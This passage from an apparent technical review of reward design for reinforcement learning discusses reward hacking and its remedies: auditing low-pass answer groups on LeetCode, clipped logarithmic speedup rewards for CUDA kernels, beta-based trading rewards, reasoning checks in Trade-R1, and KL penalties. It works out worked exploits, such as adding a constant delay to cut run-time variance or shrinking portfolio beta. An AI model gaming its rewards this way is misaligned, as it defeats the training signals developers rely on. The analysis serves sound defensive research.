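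To reduce the number of checks, they audit the groups with the fewest passing answers first. A hack gets the largest advantage when few other answers pass, so catching it there removes the most reinforcement. They tested this on LeetCode programming problems, starting from a model that hacked in about 24% of its answers. With the reversed reward, hacking fell to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order left hacking between 36% and 52% late in training and used about twice as many checks.

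In Countdown-Code, the enlarged penalty reduced hacking during actual training, but the final models were 6 to 12 points less accurate on new problems than those trained with the audit of low-pass groups. The remedy depends on a reliable second check, and hacks that pass both checks would still earn full reward. Without the division, the penalty would have no limit and the enlarged correction would give the right average update, though a rare, very large penalty makes individual updates noisier.

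### Limiting the reward for speed

Speedup rewards need a limit at the other end, because a false reading can make them arbitrarily large. Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, take the base-2 logarithm of the speedup $S$ and restrict it to a fixed range:

$$R_{\text{speed}} = \text{clip}(\log_2 S,\; -0.5,\; 4)$$

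With a base-2 logarithmic reward, each doubling of speed adds 1 to the reward, up to a cap at a speedup of 16. For programs with speedups of 1, 1.2, 1.5 and a falsely measured 100, group normalisation then gives advantages of −0.65, −0.51, −0.33 and 1.49. With raw speedups, the first three programs were almost tied at about −0.5. The logarithm restores some of the difference between them, but the false reading, which only more accurate timing can remove, still gets nearly the same advantage.

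The limit also removes the incentive for real improvements beyond 16-fold, such as the 64-fold speedup for the diagonal matrix. It can also interact badly with other reward terms. Mahmud and colleagues subtract half of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of a program's run time divided by its mean). If a program 64 times faster than the reference added a constant delay that doubled its run time, it would still earn the maximum of 4 for speed, and its coefficient of variation would halve. If that coefficient was originally 0.2, the total reward would rise by 0.05. This example is calculated from the formula, and they do not report a model doing it.

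Their trained system produced faster programs than strong competing models. It also used a learned score for code structure and several rounds of feedback, so the gains cannot be attributed to the logarithm or the limit.

### Mixing several rewards

A mixed reward can stop an agent from sacrificing everything to one ratio, but it may bring in new ratios. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, combine four terms:

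$$w_1(\text{annual return}) - w_2(\text{downside risk}) + w_3\,\frac{\mu_p - \mu_b}{\beta_p} + w_4\,\frac{\text{annual return} - \text{risk-free rate}}{\beta_p}$$

Here $\mu_p$ and $\mu_b$ are the average returns of the portfolio and a benchmark, and $\beta_p$ measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. The downside term counts only losses, so it never penalises a gain. The paper describes the whole reward as monotonic, which is true if $\beta_p$ stays fixed.

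The agent chooses the portfolio and can therefore change $\beta_p$. Earning 6% above the risk-free rate with a $\beta_p$ of 1 gives a last term of 0.06 before weighting, while earning only 1% above it with a $\beta_p$ of 0.01 gives 1. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the reward is bounded because $\beta_p$ is typically at least 0.3, but an agent that can hold cash or bet against shares can go below that. They also choose the reward's four weights by training agents with different combinations and comparing the results on past prices, which can favour weights that happened to suit those prices.

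Rewarding profit alone, without any adjustment, is not safe either. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, warn that optimising only realised profit can encourage policies that exploit volatility instead of learning reasoning that lasts. This is their argument about an earlier trading model, Trading-R1, not an experimental finding. The argument is plausible because a volatile asset produces more large gains by luck, and training reinforces the choices that preceded them.

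Their remedy is to check the model's reasoning as well as its profit. A second language model scores whether the evidence, the reasoning and the decision agree, giving a number $s$ between 0 and 1. One version of the reward adds $2s$ to the market return $r$. The other multiplies the return:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5 + s) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ r\,(2 - s) & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

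A gain of 10% gives a reward of 0.15 with perfect reasoning and 0.05 with the worst. A loss of 10% gives −0.10 with perfect reasoning and −0.20 with the worst. Sun and colleagues report that the multiplied version reduced reward hacking and transferred best from Chinese shares to American ones. But the test period lasted only four months, and one of their measures of reasoning quality was the same score $s$ used in training.

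They also use GRPO with its division by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel part of the remedy. If all eight answers in a group make a profit with equally poor reasoning, the formula halves every reward, and the division then restores the original advantages. Subtracting the group's mean is enough to remove the market's overall trend, which they credit to normalising within a group.

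### Staying close to a reference policy

Many systems penalise the policy for moving away from a reference, usually the model before reinforcement learning. In the form that Ono and colleagues describe, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the second term, the KL divergence, grows as the policy's probabilities depart from the reference's. This discourages answers unlike those on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are least reliable.

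The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the reference produces an exploit once in a million answers, every other answer earns 0, and $\beta$ is 1. If the exploit earns 4, it remains rarer than one in 10,000. Its probability rises to about 2% if it earns 10, and to more than 99% if it earns 20. Regularisation therefore gives little protection against a ratio with no upper limit, and works better when the designer also limits the reward.

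A larger penalty weight $\beta$ protects more against reward hacking but also limits real improvements, which may require answers that the reference model rarely produces. Mahmud and colleagues set this penalty to zero so that their model could move freely away from its starting point.

### Which remedy for which fault

| Fault | Remedy | What it costs or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A better outcome lowers the score | Gini deviation with a weight of at most 1, or the manipulation-proof measure | The designer must choose how much caution to reward |
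| The ratio ignores how much the agent does | The manipulation-proof measure, or a penalty subtracted from the mean | The best amount of activity depends on the chosen aversion to risk |
| The standard deviation is close to zero | A large floor, or a denominator fixed in advance | Steadiness earns less, or nothing |
| The data contain no crash | More data, or simulated crashes | No change of formula can replace the missing loss |
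| Trivial differences produce large updates | Subtract only the mean, divide by the batch's spread, or drop all-fail groups | Slower learning on some prompts, renewed magnification if a whole batch fails, or extra sampling |
| The penalty on a caught hack has a limit | Audit whole groups and reward hacks less than honest failures | A reliable second check |
| A false run time gives a huge speedup | A better clock, with a logarithm and an upper limit | No reward for real gains above the limit |
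| Profit comes from luck or volatility | A separate check on the reasoning | The checker can be wrong, and the division can cancel its effect |
| The policy moves to answers the reward model judges badly | A penalty for leaving the reference policy | Slower improvement, and little protection if the reward is unlimited |
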